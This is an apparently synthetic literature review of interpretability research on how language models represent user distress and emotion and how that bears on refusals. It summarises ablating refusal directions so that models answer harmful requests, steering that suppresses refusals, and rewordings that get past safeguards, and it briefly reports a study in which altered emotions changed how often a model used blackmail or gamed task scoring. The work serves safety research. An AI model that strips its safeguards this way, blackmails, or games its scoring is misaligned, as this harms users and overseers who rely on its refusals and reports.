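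Wang and colleagues report the same pattern in Qwen2.5 7B, but their figures are less clear. Removing the top four neurons per layer had only 18 to 33% of the effect of removing 512, so the emotional tone depends on many more neurons than those. Removing 512 random neurons did far less than removing the top four, which supports their choice of neurons. The evidence for the attention heads is weaker. Removing one random head per layer reduced the emotion score by 129, compared with 62 to 153 for the heads they had selected.

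Wang and colleagues controlled the tone of replies by combining several hundred neurons and attention heads into a "circuit" for each emotion and increasing their activity while the model replied without any instruction about emotion. GPT-4o mini rated 99.65% of Llama's replies to new accounts as expressing the intended emotion, compared with 91.22% when the researchers steered along the directions instead. In Qwen, the circuits succeeded only 66% of the time, ranging from 18% for anger to 100% for disgust. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes Qwen harder to steer toward negative emotions, but this doesn't explain why the circuit for disgust, also a negative emotion, always succeeded.

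All six versions of an account describe the same events, so the user's situation can't explain the differences between them. The fear direction separates cases where the model is about to write fearfully from those where it is about to use another tone. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier studies, including that of Tak and colleagues, examined a different process, how models recognize emotion in text. A model can recognize that the shed owner is frightened and still be about to reply calmly, in which case the direction for expressing fear may not reflect the user's fear at all. Steering along that direction could produce a panicked answer about bolt cutters, but it wouldn't show what happens when the model represents its user as panicking.

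### Whose emotion the activations encode

Even small models can keep track of which character in a story feels what. Tigges and colleagues wrote stories in which, for example, John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The story ends with "John feels very", and the model should favour "nervous" over "excited". Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model they tried that could do this. Some of its attention heads focused mainly on the comma after the phrase about the relevant character's preference. Replacing the information these heads took from the commas with that from a story with the opposite preferences weakened the model's lean toward the right word by 37%. Replacing the information from the words before the commas had about the same effect. A probe applied only to a word such as "shaking" could therefore miss information that the model has stored at the next punctuation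 mark.

These stories name their characters, whereas a chat user is usually an unnamed "I". Bollepally and colleagues tested something closer to a conversation. They told Llama 3.2 3B to act as a medical assistant and reply to 200 emotional messages in one or two sentences each. They ran each message and each reply through the model separately and measured how closely the activations matched the direction for the user's emotion. The average cosine similarity was 0.239 for the messages and 0.125 for the replies. The similarity fell most from message to reply for furious users and rose slightly for grateful ones. None of the replies to devastated users had "devastated" as their closest match among the ten emotions.

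The model's replies often did not mirror the user's emotion, so a probe may give different results depending on whose words it reads. The researchers used one set of directions for both speakers and processed each text on its own. Their figures therefore compare the emotional content of two texts and can't show whether the model, while replying, holds separate values for the user's state and its own tone.

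Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, also trained probes on conversations about personal difficulties. They presented 653 concerns in six framings, such as a formal record or a request for supportive advice. The probes classified each of the model's replies as either restrained or reading more into the message than the user had said. On framings left out of training, their balanced accuracy was about 72 to 83%, where chance is 50%. However, the activations came from the end of the reply, so the probes had access to the reply they were classifying, while the word-based classifier used for comparison was given only the prompt. The probes were also classifying the style of the model's reply, which did not require them to detect the user's distress.

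Research on models' representations of their users has mostly dealt with demographics. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), probes for attributes such as race reached 100% accuracy within the first half of the layers, but some users had stated the attribute when they introduced themselves. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces how a model infers that a user is male from the user's fondness for lifting weights. That experiment used a template that forced the model to state the user's gender, so it can't show whether the inference affects ordinary replies.

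A classifier can often identify these attributes from the words alone, so it would help to test probes on messages whose vocabulary differs from the training data. Garg gives an example from research on whether models represent truth, in which a text classifier trained on statements about which number is larger did no better than chance at judging translations from Spanish, while a probe on the model's activations scored 97%. For distress, a researcher could train a probe on messages like "I am shaking and I can't calm down" and test it on "The bailiffs come at nine and I haven't slept since Sunday." These messages share almost no words that signal distress, so success would be harder to attribute to word counting.

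Separating the user's distress from the model's own tone would also require conversations in which the two vary independently, so that some distressed users get calm replies and some calm users get distressed ones. One probe would be trained to detect the user's state and another the tone of the reply, and each would have to stay accurate when the other variable changed. None of these studies trains such a pair of probes, and there seems to be no published probe that isolates user distress. The experiments closest to the question use representations of refusal instead. Miao and colleagues measured how distressed openings changed features related to refusal, and Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, studied disclosures of suicidal thoughts with a refusal direction derived from other kinds of requests.

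### Decoding without use

Even a probe that isolated user distress would not show that distress affects refusal. Chen and colleagues found that the directions that best read a user attribute were not the best for changing the model's behaviour. They trained one set of probes after adding the words "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation, and another at the end of the user's own message. The first set was more accurate (94% compared with 91% for gender). But when used to steer the model on gender, it changed the answers as intended for only 80% of the test questions, compared with 93% for the second set. That difference is only four questions out of 30, but the second set also steered better for the other three attributes.

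The shed example shows how a model could encode distress and never use it to decide whether to refuse. Suppose again that activations have three numbers and that the distress direction is d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The calm message produces (0.5, 0.25, 3) and the distressed one produces (2, 1, 3). Their values along d are 0.5 and 2, so a probe that calls everything above 1 "distressed" is right both times. Now take two models with these same activations. Each refuses if its refusal score is above 4, but they calculate the score differently:

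| Model | Refusal score | Calm message | Distressed message | Distressed message with d ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Third number | 3, answers | 3, answers | 3, answers |
| B | First number plus third | 3.5, answers | 5, refuses | 3.8, answers |

The probe is equally accurate for both models, because it depends only on the activations and not on what later layers do with them.

Seeing the model refuse wouldn't show that d caused the refusal either. Suppose the word "shaking" also raised the third number from 3 to 5 because of an association with emergencies. Model A would then refuse the distressed user, and the probe would still detect the distress correctly. But ablating d would leave the third number at 5, so the model would still refuse.

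## Refusal as a direction in the activations

Refusal is much easier to locate in a model's activations than the user's distress, because researchers can tell from the reply whether the model refused.

### A single direction

Most of this research builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a refusal direction r by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They took the activations from the markers that follow the user's message in the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to reply.

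Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. When Arditi and colleagues ablated r throughout the model, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests.

The altered models scored about as well as before on most general tests of knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that the intervention didn't stop them from refusing simply by damaging them. The researchers also found that the strings of near-meaningless text that attackers append to harmful requests lowered the value along r, while random strings of the same length did not.

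The side effects of ablation differ between models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ablated a refusal direction in OLMo-3 7B. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, but accuracy on moral judgments changed by only two percentage points. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of ablation lowered that accuracy from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions left it at about 75%. Llama's refusal direction therefore seems to overlap with something the model uses for moral judgment.

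For the shed owner, we can measure whether h·r is higher for the distressed message than for the calm one. But a higher value would be ambiguous, because the harmful requests used to find r were also the ones the models refused, so r could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two.

### Harmfulness without refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by including harmful requests that models answer and harmless ones they refuse. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing markers. At the end of the request, activations clustered by harmfulness, so those for a harmless request that the model refused still resembled those for other harmless requests. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those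 for harmful requests that the model refused. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction, and in Llama 2 its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1.

Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. They conclude that steering toward refusal does not reverse the model's judgment of harm.

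The test shows that the directions have different effects, but it can't fully support that conclusion, because "No" is also a way to refuse. In the researchers' example of a request about a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". Steering toward refusal may therefore produce "No" regardless of what the model represents about harm. The researchers confirmed, in a reply to a reader of a post about the work, that the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of "No" answers.

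Reblitz-Richardson tried the same test on other models. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's answers. It reversed 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers at first, but none in a stricter comparison with random directions of equal strength. The causal evidence for a harmfulness direction is therefore stronger in some models than in others.

The separation also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) found distinct harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, but in Llama 3.1 8B the two are closely aligned around layer 12 and diverge only in the late layers. The paper also measured both directions for three kinds of rewording that get models to answer harmful requests. The first lowered the refusal value but left harmfulness high, the second lowered harmfulness while the refusal direction stayed active, and the third lowered both. Wording can therefore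 affect the two separately. With the second kind, the model complied even though the refusal direction was active, so a high value there doesn't guarantee a refusal.

If harmfulness is distinct from refusal, other information might influence refusal too. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs, then repeated the swap using only 16 directions that represent moral content. The restricted swap reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on moral judgment but 24% of its effect on refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding shares were 79% and 85%. So in OLMo-3, most of what changes refusal seems to lie outside the moral directions and could include information about distress. However, the sample was small, and a confidence interval for the difference between the two OLMo-3 shares includes zero. The pairs were also not designed to vary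 the user's emotion.

### Several directions and several styles

Two directions at right angles can still depend on each other, because changing one in an early layer may alter the other in a later layer. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for refusal directions that barely affect each other under ablation. The search found several, and ablating each one produced more compliance with harmful requests than a random intervention did. Directions found later had weaker effects, either because the search became harder or because a model has only a few such directions.

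Joad and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions that treat the model as a person, and requests too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Steering along them changed the style of the refusal. The direction for questions about personhood produced replies stressing that the model is not human, the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality.

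Every direction had nearly the same effect on refusal rates. At the reported strength, Gemma refused 92 to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones, which left little room for the directions to differ. But Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and found much the same trade-off between the two rates for each direction.

Ablation revealed more variety. When Gemma was given requests it normally refused, ablating any one of the eleven directions stopped at most 14% of the refusals, while ablating a direction calculated from a mixture of all eleven kinds stopped 81%. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were at most 39% and 70%. The kinds of refusal therefore share a component that a direction from one narrow category captures poorly. That may be why a single direction worked so well for Arditi and colleagues, who averaged over many harmful topics. The sparse autoencoder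 results are consistent with this, since they showed a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and other features specific to a style or subject.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals on safety grounds with refusals for lack of knowledge. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched requests. A set might include a request for a fictional person's phone number, which the model can't know, a request for a real private person's number, which it shouldn't reveal, and an answerable version of each. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. Probes trained on safety refusals were 80 to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give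 50%.

The part of the direction specific to each kind became prominent only in the final layers. Son and colleagues infer that a model first determines whether to refuse and then determines the grounds. However, the asymmetry between the probes was already present in the early layers, so the activations probably contain some information about the grounds before the refusal is supposedly determined.

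A refusal prompted by distress might share the general component and add late features about concern for the user. A direction calculated from ordinary refusals could therefore miss part of what happens when a model deflects a distressed user. Neither study tested this or included supportive or crisis replies among its categories.

### Before the first word

Models process the whole prompt before they write anything, so researchers can check whether a refusal is predictable at that point. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at each layer of three models on activations from the last token of the prompt. They used about 10,000 requests, half labelled "refuse" and half "answer". To keep the probes from relying on style, they had another model rewrite requests from each half in the style of the other. They also kept similar requests in the same set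 when splitting the data for training and testing. The best linear probes in the first half of each model's layers were 99.2 to 99.5% accurate.

But the labels came mainly from the type of request rather than from what each model did. A probe could score 99% by detecting only harmfulness, which Zhao and colleagues found to be distinct from refusal. Collu and colleagues acknowledge that different models refuse different requests, which may confound the labels.

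*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) provides better evidence that refusals can be predicted early, using the model's own refusals. The researchers calculated a refusal direction at each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-VL-27B. From layer 31, the refused request scored higher on this direction than the answered one in more than 95% of pairs of held-out requests. At layers 50 to 55, this rose to over 99%. Researchers could therefore look for an effect of the shed owner's distress on refusal before the first word of the apology appears.

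In reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, the end of the prompt may be too early to measure refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that steering against refusal worked less well when the written reasoning stayed fixed than when the model could rewrite it. Reasoning produced under steering also made refusals less likely after the steering had stopped. Reblitz-Richardson began GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning with an analysis that presented a harmless request as suspect, and the model refused in all seven cases. When the analysis instead presented requests the model had refused as acceptable, it complied with six of ten. Distress might therefore affect refusal when a reasoning model writes something like "the user seems unstable", even if it had little effect on the activations before that.

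### The same commitment, a different response

Xu and colleagues mainly studied whether refusal depends on a speaker's commitment to a claim. A person who writes "They're stealing our jobs." endorses a stereotype. Changing the full stop to a question mark removes the endorsement, and adding "Yes" after the question restores it. Across 108 matched sets, Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused 29.6% of the direct statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the questions followed by an affirmation.

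In 13 of the 108 sets, the model refused the statement but answered both the question and the affirmed question. All 13 answers to the affirmed questions endorsed the original claim, so the affirmed questions conveyed the statement's meaning without triggering a refusal. The researchers then kept the affirmed question as the prompt but replaced the activations of its last 21 tokens at layer 52 with those from the statement. The model refused in 12 of the 13 cases.

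That 92% applies only to cases that the researchers selected because the two prompts had produced different responses. It isn't the share of all refusals that the internal difference accounts for, or of all requests that the replacement would change. The model had answered 76 of the 108 direct statements, so those sets had no refusal to restore. Selection also made success more likely, since every replacement came from a prompt that the model had refused and copied almost everything at the end of that prompt. With only 13 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to nearly 100%.

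The researchers also tested parts of the difference separately. The part along the change from statement to question restored refusal in 11 of the 13 cases, while the remainder and random directions restored it in none. When the researchers removed the effective part's component along a separately calculated refusal direction, it restored refusal in only one case. This is good evidence that the change in wording affected these responses largely by shifting the model's activations along the refusal direction.

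Xu and colleagues also averaged the differences from the 13 cases and added the average to 15 new ones. Refusal returned in 11 of the 15, compared with at most two for any random direction. The same addition made the model refuse two of 26 harmless prompts. Because the cases were new, the correction wasn't tested on the data used to build it. But these cases were also selected for a mismatch, so the 73% success rate still doesn't apply to requests in general.

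The shed experiment could use the same kind of replacement, copying activations from the distressed message into the model as it processes the calm one. But the two openings contain different information about the user, whereas Xu and colleagues tried to keep the meaning the same. Copying the full activations would also transfer the effects of word associations.

### Three routes from distress to refusal

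Distress could change how harmful the request seems, act on refusal directly, or trigger a separate supportive or crisis response. The separation of harmfulness from refusal makes it possible to look for each one. For the shed owner, one might expect:

| Route | Value along the harmfulness direction | Value along the refusal direction | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived harm | Rises | Rises | Declines because the tools could be dangerous |
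| Direct effect on refusal | Stays the same | Rises | Apologizes without a relevant reason |
| Supportive or crisis response | May stay the same | May stay the same | Offers comfort and never mentions the padlock |

A model may be right to judge a request more harmful when the user is distressed. A question about medication doses, for example, may carry more risk when it comes from someone in despair. The same inference would be much harder to justify for the padlock. If distress changes refusals by this route, then holding the harmfulness value at its level for the calm wording, while keeping the distressed wording, should remove the extra refusals.

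If the refusals remained, distress could be acting on refusal directly. Two findings make this plausible. Zhao and colleagues found that some harmless requests were refused even though they clustered with other harmless ones until the end of the user's message. Xu and colleagues found that a small change of form moved the model along the refusal direction. Miao and colleagues' intervention on features aligned with refusal can't distinguish this direct route from one through perceived harm, because both end in the same shift toward refusal.

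A model could give a supportive response without using the ordinary refusal direction. It may have learned to answer signs of crisis with sympathy and a referral instead of the advice about bolt cutters. This is most likely when a user discloses suicidal thoughts, and such a reply may be what that user needs. To study this, researchers would need to calculate a direction from supportive replies and ordinary answers to the same requests.

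## Steering experiments: changing emotion inside the model

Researchers can also leave the prompt alone, steer a model along an emotion direction while it answers, and count how many requests it refuses.

### Happiness and harmful requests

*Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and controlling concepts inside models, includes an early experiment in steering emotion. The researchers had GPT-4 write more than 1,200 short scenarios meant to evoke happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise or disgust without naming the emotion. The scenarios addressed the model being tested, Llama 2 13B, as "you", as if the events were happening to it. The researchers derived a direction for each emotion from the model's activations, then added these directions while it responded to 500 harmful instructions.

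The unaltered model complied with none of the instructions, and adding sadness didn't change that. Adding happiness made it comply with all of them. When asked how to kill someone, the model with happiness added wrote that it was thrilled to help. With sadness added, it generated an apology, a statement that it didn't know what it had done wrong, and a plea for the user not to leave.

The researchers compare this result with findings that people comply with requests more readily when they're in a good mood. We can learn little from the sadness result, because compliance was already at zero and couldn't fall. The experiment also didn't test harmless requests or steering in a random direction at the same strength, so we can't tell how much of the effect was specific to happiness. The researchers describe the emotion as the model's own mood, not the user's.

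### From labelled texts to two axes

Sun and colleagues replaced separate emotions with the two scales that define distress, valence and arousal. They worked in four steps:

1. They ran texts labelled with exactly one of 27 emotions, or as neutral, through the model. For each emotion e they computed a vector v_e = μ_e − μ_neutral, the average activation for that emotion minus the average for neutral texts.
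2. They asked the model to rate each emotion word from −1 to 1 for valence and arousal. Llama 3.1 8B gave fear a valence of −0.70 and an arousal of 0.80, and gave sadness −0.80 and −0.60.
3. They subtracted the average of the 27 vectors from each one and found the few directions along which the results differ most, called principal components. Each emotion then has a short list of coordinates, z_e.
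4. They used ridge regression to predict the ratings from these coordinates.

For the valence ratings y_e, ridge regression finds the weights β that minimize

Σ(z_e·β − y_e)² + λ‖β‖²

where the ratings are measured from their average. The first term penalizes wrong predictions. The second penalizes large weights, which helps prevent the formula from fitting accidents in only 27 data points. The weights convert back into a direction in activation space, which is the valence axis. The researchers found an arousal axis the same way and made the two perpendicular.

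In Llama, the emotions' positions on the axes correlated with the model's ratings at up to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The axes were fitted to these ratings, so comparing the positions of other words with human ratings is a harder test. Sun and colleagues did this for 44,728 English words and found a correlation of 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, which means the arousal axis accounts for about 5% of the variation in human arousal ratings. They point out that a word's arousal depends heavily on context.

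Llama's own ratings may also have contributed. Llama gave negative arousal ratings to only two of the 27 emotions, sadness and disappointment, and the next lowest were relief, remorse and grief. The low end of the axis may therefore represent dejection as much as calm. When Sun and colleagues steered Llama's open-ended writing as strongly as they could toward high arousal, a separate model rated the text's arousal 0.50 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale. Steering toward low arousal lowered the rating by only 0.16. Steering toward positive valence raised the arousal rating by 0.49, so the two axes don't affect the text independently.

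The emotions form a rough circle on the two axes, as they do in a well-known psychological model. Sun and colleagues report that Anthropic found a similar arrangement in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Miao and colleagues report that altering emotion representations in the Anthropic study changed how often the model used blackmail or exploited flaws in how its tasks were scored.

### Refusals under steering

Sun and colleagues then steered Llama along each axis at every layer and token. They tested it on harmful requests from HarmBench and on mostly harmless ones from OKTest and XSTest, which are designed to expose unnecessary refusals. A separate classifier identified the refusals.

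At the strongest setting, raising arousal cut refusals on HarmBench from 87% to 5%. Lowering arousal increased refusals from 20% to 86% on OKTest and from 8% to 86% on XSTest. However, 29 to 71% of outputs were abnormal at this strength. If the refusal rates include every output, at least 15% of the OKTest replies were both abnormal and counted as refusals.

Weaker steering is more informative. At strengths up to 0.20, fewer than 2% of outputs were abnormal. These are the results for HarmBench:

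| Arousal steering | Refusal rate | Probability of opening with a refusal word | Change in log-odds of refusal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 93.5% | 96.8% | +5.20 |
| −0.10 | 90.0% | 92.5% | +1.89 |
| None | 86.5% | 89.6% | 0 |
| +0.10 | 82.5% | 86.0% | −2.18 |
| +0.30 | 59.5% | 65.4% | −5.63 |

At a strength of 0.10, steering raised refusals by 3.5 percentage points or lowered them by 4, only slightly more than the changes of up to 2 or 3 points from random directions. The 27-point drop at +0.30 is much larger than any change the random directions produced.

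A ceiling effect largely explains why refusals seem to fall more easily than they rise. The unsteered model already refused 86.5% of the requests, which left only 13.5 points for an increase. The last column, which compares the probabilities of words typical of refusal and of compliance on a logarithmic scale, is less affected by the ceiling. Its changes at −0.30 and +0.30 are nearly the same size, even though refusals rose by 7 points in one case and fell by 27 in the other. OKTest and XSTest leave much more room for an increase, and they are closer to the padlock question because most of their requests are harmless.

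Valence had a less consistent effect. On XSTest, steering it to −0.30 raised refusals from 8% to 55%, and steering it to +0.30 lowered them to 2%. The pattern was less clear on the other test sets.

Sun and colleagues also steered arousal in two Qwen3 models, which needed about seven times the strength for comparable effects. On HarmBench, Qwen3 14B refused 95.5% of requests at the lowest arousal setting, 89.5% without steering and 67.0% at the highest. Fewer than 1% of its outputs were abnormal at any setting, which makes this the study's cleanest evidence that the axis can affect refusals. Qwen3 8B's refusal rate also fell to 67.0% at the highest setting, but 17% of its outputs there were abnormal. At a third of the maximum strength in either direction, the rate stayed between 87% and 89%. The Qwen tests covered only harmful requests, so the evidence on harmless ones comes entirely from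 Llama.

### What the axes predict for distress

On XSTest, steering toward negative valence raised refusals, while steering toward high arousal lowered them. Distress involves both, so whether a distressed state would increase refusals would depend on how much of each it contains.

Sun and colleagues also steered Llama with the vectors for six individual emotions, which provides a more direct test. The table shows Llama's ratings of each emotion and its refusal rates on HarmBench, where it refused 86.5% without steering:

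| Emotion added | Valence | Arousal | Refusal rate at 0.10 | Refusal rate at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.67 | 0.87 | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Disgust | −0.80 | 0.73 | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| Fear | −0.70 | 0.80 | 90.5% | 94.0% |
| Sadness | −0.80 | −0.60 | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Joy | 0.90 | 0.87 | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| Excitement | 0.87 | 0.93 | 90.5% | 94.0% |

All six emotions increased refusals, including fear, the closest of them to distress. Sun and colleagues explain the individual vectors' effects as mixtures of valence and arousal, but this doesn't explain excitement's effect. Llama rated excitement as very pleasant and higher in arousal than any other emotion, so both axes predict fewer refusals, not more.

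Another possible explanation is that the vectors share a component that increases refusals. Each vector is the difference between an emotion and neutral text, so all of them contain whatever distinguishes emotional text in general. Sun and colleagues removed this common part when they subtracted the average vector to find the axes. If it increases refusals, the model might also refuse to advise an overjoyed shed owner about bolt cutters. Steering along the average of the 27 vectors would be a simple test, but Sun and colleagues don't report doing so.

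The result for joy also conflicts with *Representation Engineering*, where adding happiness eliminated refusals. The two studies used different models, texts and steering strengths, so both results could be correct, but the conflict does mean that adding happiness doesn't always make a model comply more.

### The lexical account

The word-based explanation that Sun and colleagues propose, which they call lexical mediation, builds on how a model chooses its next word. The model compares its final activation h with a stored vector u for each word. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the score of a word is h·u. If steering adds αv to the final activation, the score becomes

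(h + αv)·u = h·u + α(v·u)

The log-odds of "can't" over "Here" therefore change by α v·(u_can't − u_Here). If v points more toward "Here" than toward "can't", the model becomes more likely to start with "Here", and then continues with an answer. This can happen without any change in how the model represents the request's harmfulness.

These words distinguish refusals well. Llama used "I can't" in 77.1% of its refusals and in none of its compliant replies, while 19.1% of the helpful replies began with "Here". Arousal steering also changed the odds of refusal words along with the refusal rate, but this would happen whatever caused the refusal rate to change. For example, if steering made a request about cutting a padlock seem more suspicious, "can't" would become more likely too.

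A better test is whether the stored word vectors line up with the axes. The vectors for refusal words have an average valence of −0.011 and arousal of −0.007, while those for compliance words average 0.012 and about zero. These figures put the difference in valence at about three times the difference in arousal, although arousal had the more consistent effect on refusals. They are also inconsistent with the paper's reported angle of 256° for the difference, which would make arousal the larger component.

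Other results are equally inconclusive. Removing the 50 neurons most closely aligned with refusal words reduced refusals by about 2%, and removing 500 reduced them by about 5%. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction is 86.5° from the plane of valence and arousal, so steering within the plane hardly moves an activation along the refusal direction directly. That is compatible with a separate lexical route, but later layers could still turn the steering into a change along the refusal direction.

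High arousal also made Llama more likely to agree with a user's stated opinion. On political questions, it agreed 61% of the time at −0.30, 78% without steering and 84% at +0.30. These were multiple-choice questions, so the odds of "can't" and "Here" don't explain which option it picked.

### Freezing 21 words

Sun and colleagues tested the lexical account by freezing the scores of 21 words typical of either refusal or compliance. They recorded each word's score when the model was about to begin its reply, then used that score at every later step. The model could still choose the words, but could not adjust their scores as it wrote. The results on HarmBench were:

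| | Refusals without steering | Refusals with arousal at −0.10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No words frozen | 86.5% | 90.0% | 3.5 points |
| 21 random words frozen | 86.5% | 90.0% | 3.5 points |
| 21 refusal and compliance words frozen | 26.0% | 44.0% | 18 points |

Freezing these words made refusals fall sharply, but the effect of steering grew from 3.5 points to 18, contrary to their conclusion that both collapsed. Part of the growth could come from the ceiling, since a refusal rate near 90% has little room to rise. However, steering also increased the odds of refusal by a larger factor when the words were frozen (2.2 compared with 1.4), so the ceiling is probably not the whole explanation.

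The experiment may not have blocked the lexical route. The researchers recorded the scores at the start of each reply, and if steering was already active, the frozen scores included its effect. The model would then have had the same steered preference for "can't" at every later step, which could explain why the difference grew. A new experiment could block the route by steering the model but giving it the 21 words' scores from an unsteered copy processing the same text. If lower arousal still increased refusals, the effect would have to come through something other than those scores.

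Freezing common words can also spoil the text. "I" has a high score at the start of a refusal, and keeping that score could make the model insert "I" where it doesn't belong. Sun and colleagues don't report how often this test produced abnormal outputs. Random words are a weak control for such damage because most would rarely appear in the replies anyway. Words as frequent as "I" would be a better control.

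Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found that emotion steering can change which option a model favours without directly changing the next word it produces. They had models write passages about two meaningless places with names such as "Zone K7". Each model then reprocessed the same text while they added positive or negative valence only at the passages about one zone. After switching the steering off, they asked the model which zone it would like to continue in. The more positive the steering had been, the more the model favoured the steered zone.

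This effect was robust in five of seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The visible text was identical in every condition, so the difference must have come from the stored results of the earlier processing. Berg and Kaiser didn't test refusals. But if a distressed opening changes those stored results in a similar way, it could influence the reply through later computation as well as by immediately changing the odds of "can't".

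### Emotional sentences and the same axes

Sun and colleagues also checked whether emotional prompts move activations along their valence and arousal axes. Before the test requests, they put 15 negative sentences, such as "Your friend Bob is dead" and "Your family home was consumed in a fire." They attribute these sentences to the paper that introduced EmotionPrompt, but that method used encouraging sentences. All 15 lowered both valence and arousal. The sentence that caused the largest shift (−0.11 in valence and −0.07 in arousal) increased refusals by 30%.

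News of a house fire lowers arousal, which is odd but makes more sense if the low end of the axis mainly represents sadness and disappointment, as Llama's ratings suggest. The sentences also use "you", so they describe the model's misfortunes rather than the user's. The experiment did not include neutral sentences of the same form, such as "Your friend Bob is tall", so some of the increase could come from putting any irrelevant statement before a request.

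An emotional shift inside the model might accompany refusals without causing them. Testing this means keeping the emotional sentence while removing the shift. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for a different behaviour. In a text maze, a gust of wind carried the model to a reward or a punishment, sometimes after an announcement. The study found a direction in Qwen3 4B that separated good outcomes from bad ones. Adding a natural amount of this direction changed 3.8% of the model's moves, compared with at most 1% for random directions. But announcing a punishment changed about 41% of moves, and removing the direction barely altered the difference between the model's reactions to good and bad announcements (0.303 compared with 0.313). The direction could therefore influence moves, but it contributed little to the model's response to real announcements.

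### Adding a sense of control

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, another group (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a third scale, dominance, which measures how much in control a person feels. They gave Qwen3 8B the same tasks with different emotional labels and used a sparse autoencoder at layer 17 to find the features whose activity changed most. They then steered with these features at strengths from −10 to 10.

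On HarmBench, the probability of unsafe output was 52.7% lower in relative terms at a valence of −3 than at neutral, and 21.7% lower at an arousal of −3. This measure combines harmful, biased and hallucinated output, so it could fall because replies became more accurate, even if the model didn't refuse more often. Still, the arousal result fits the earlier finding that low arousal increases refusals in the same model on the same test set.

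Steering toward high dominance reduced unsafe output by an average of 68.3% relative to neutral, with the largest effect at +6. But at that setting, the model often gave a generic reply that it could not answer. Because the safety test included no harmless requests, it cannot rule out that the model became less willing to answer anything.

The researchers found similar trends on JailbreakBench and in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. In gpt-oss-20B, however, highly excited or confident states could bypass the safeguards, whereas high dominance made Qwen more restrictive. They compared their features with random ones only on a logic test, where random features caused 70.9% less variation, so it's unclear whether random features would also have changed the safety results.

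A distressed person typically feels bad, agitated and out of control. The method can steer all three scales at once, but the published safety results come from steering one at a time, so they don't include a state that resembles distress.

### Whose emotion changes

Steering an emotion could change the model's own tone, its view of the user, or its view of the whole situation. Berg and Kaiser tested this by rewriting their passages so that another person visited the zones. The effect stayed about the same size, and steering also changed the model's predictions about which zone a third person would choose. The valence seems to be attached to the place rather than to whoever visited it.

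*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes a similar test with images of people. The researchers steered an emotion as the model processed an image, then asked what the person in the image, the assistant, and someone not in the image felt. The answer about the person in the image changed most, but the other two also changed. Steering also changed whether the model described what it saw as safe or dangerous.

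If emotion steering works the same way in text, adding fear to the calm shed message might make the model treat the owner as frightened, the padlock as dangerous and itself as under threat. Any of these could lead to a refusal. So an emotion direction would be a poor tool for isolating the user's distress unless researchers also checked what else it changed.

### Changing the model's view of the user

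Steering can also target the model's impression of its user. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this in Llama 2 13B. They used 100 requests, most of them harmful, that another model had rewritten to sound less suspicious. They built vectors from yes-or-no questions in the user's voice, such as "Do I look for evidence to support my beliefs?" For each vector, they subtracted the activation for one answer from the activation for the other. They built refusal vectors from similar questions about whether the model should respond.

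The unaltered model answered 39% of the requests. Adding or subtracting the vectors at layer 13 gave these response rates:

| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to respond | 32% | 42% |
| Selfish user | 23% | 53% |
| Unlawful user | 32% | 48% |
| Close-minded user | 31% | 48% |
| Altruistic user | 38% | 38% |
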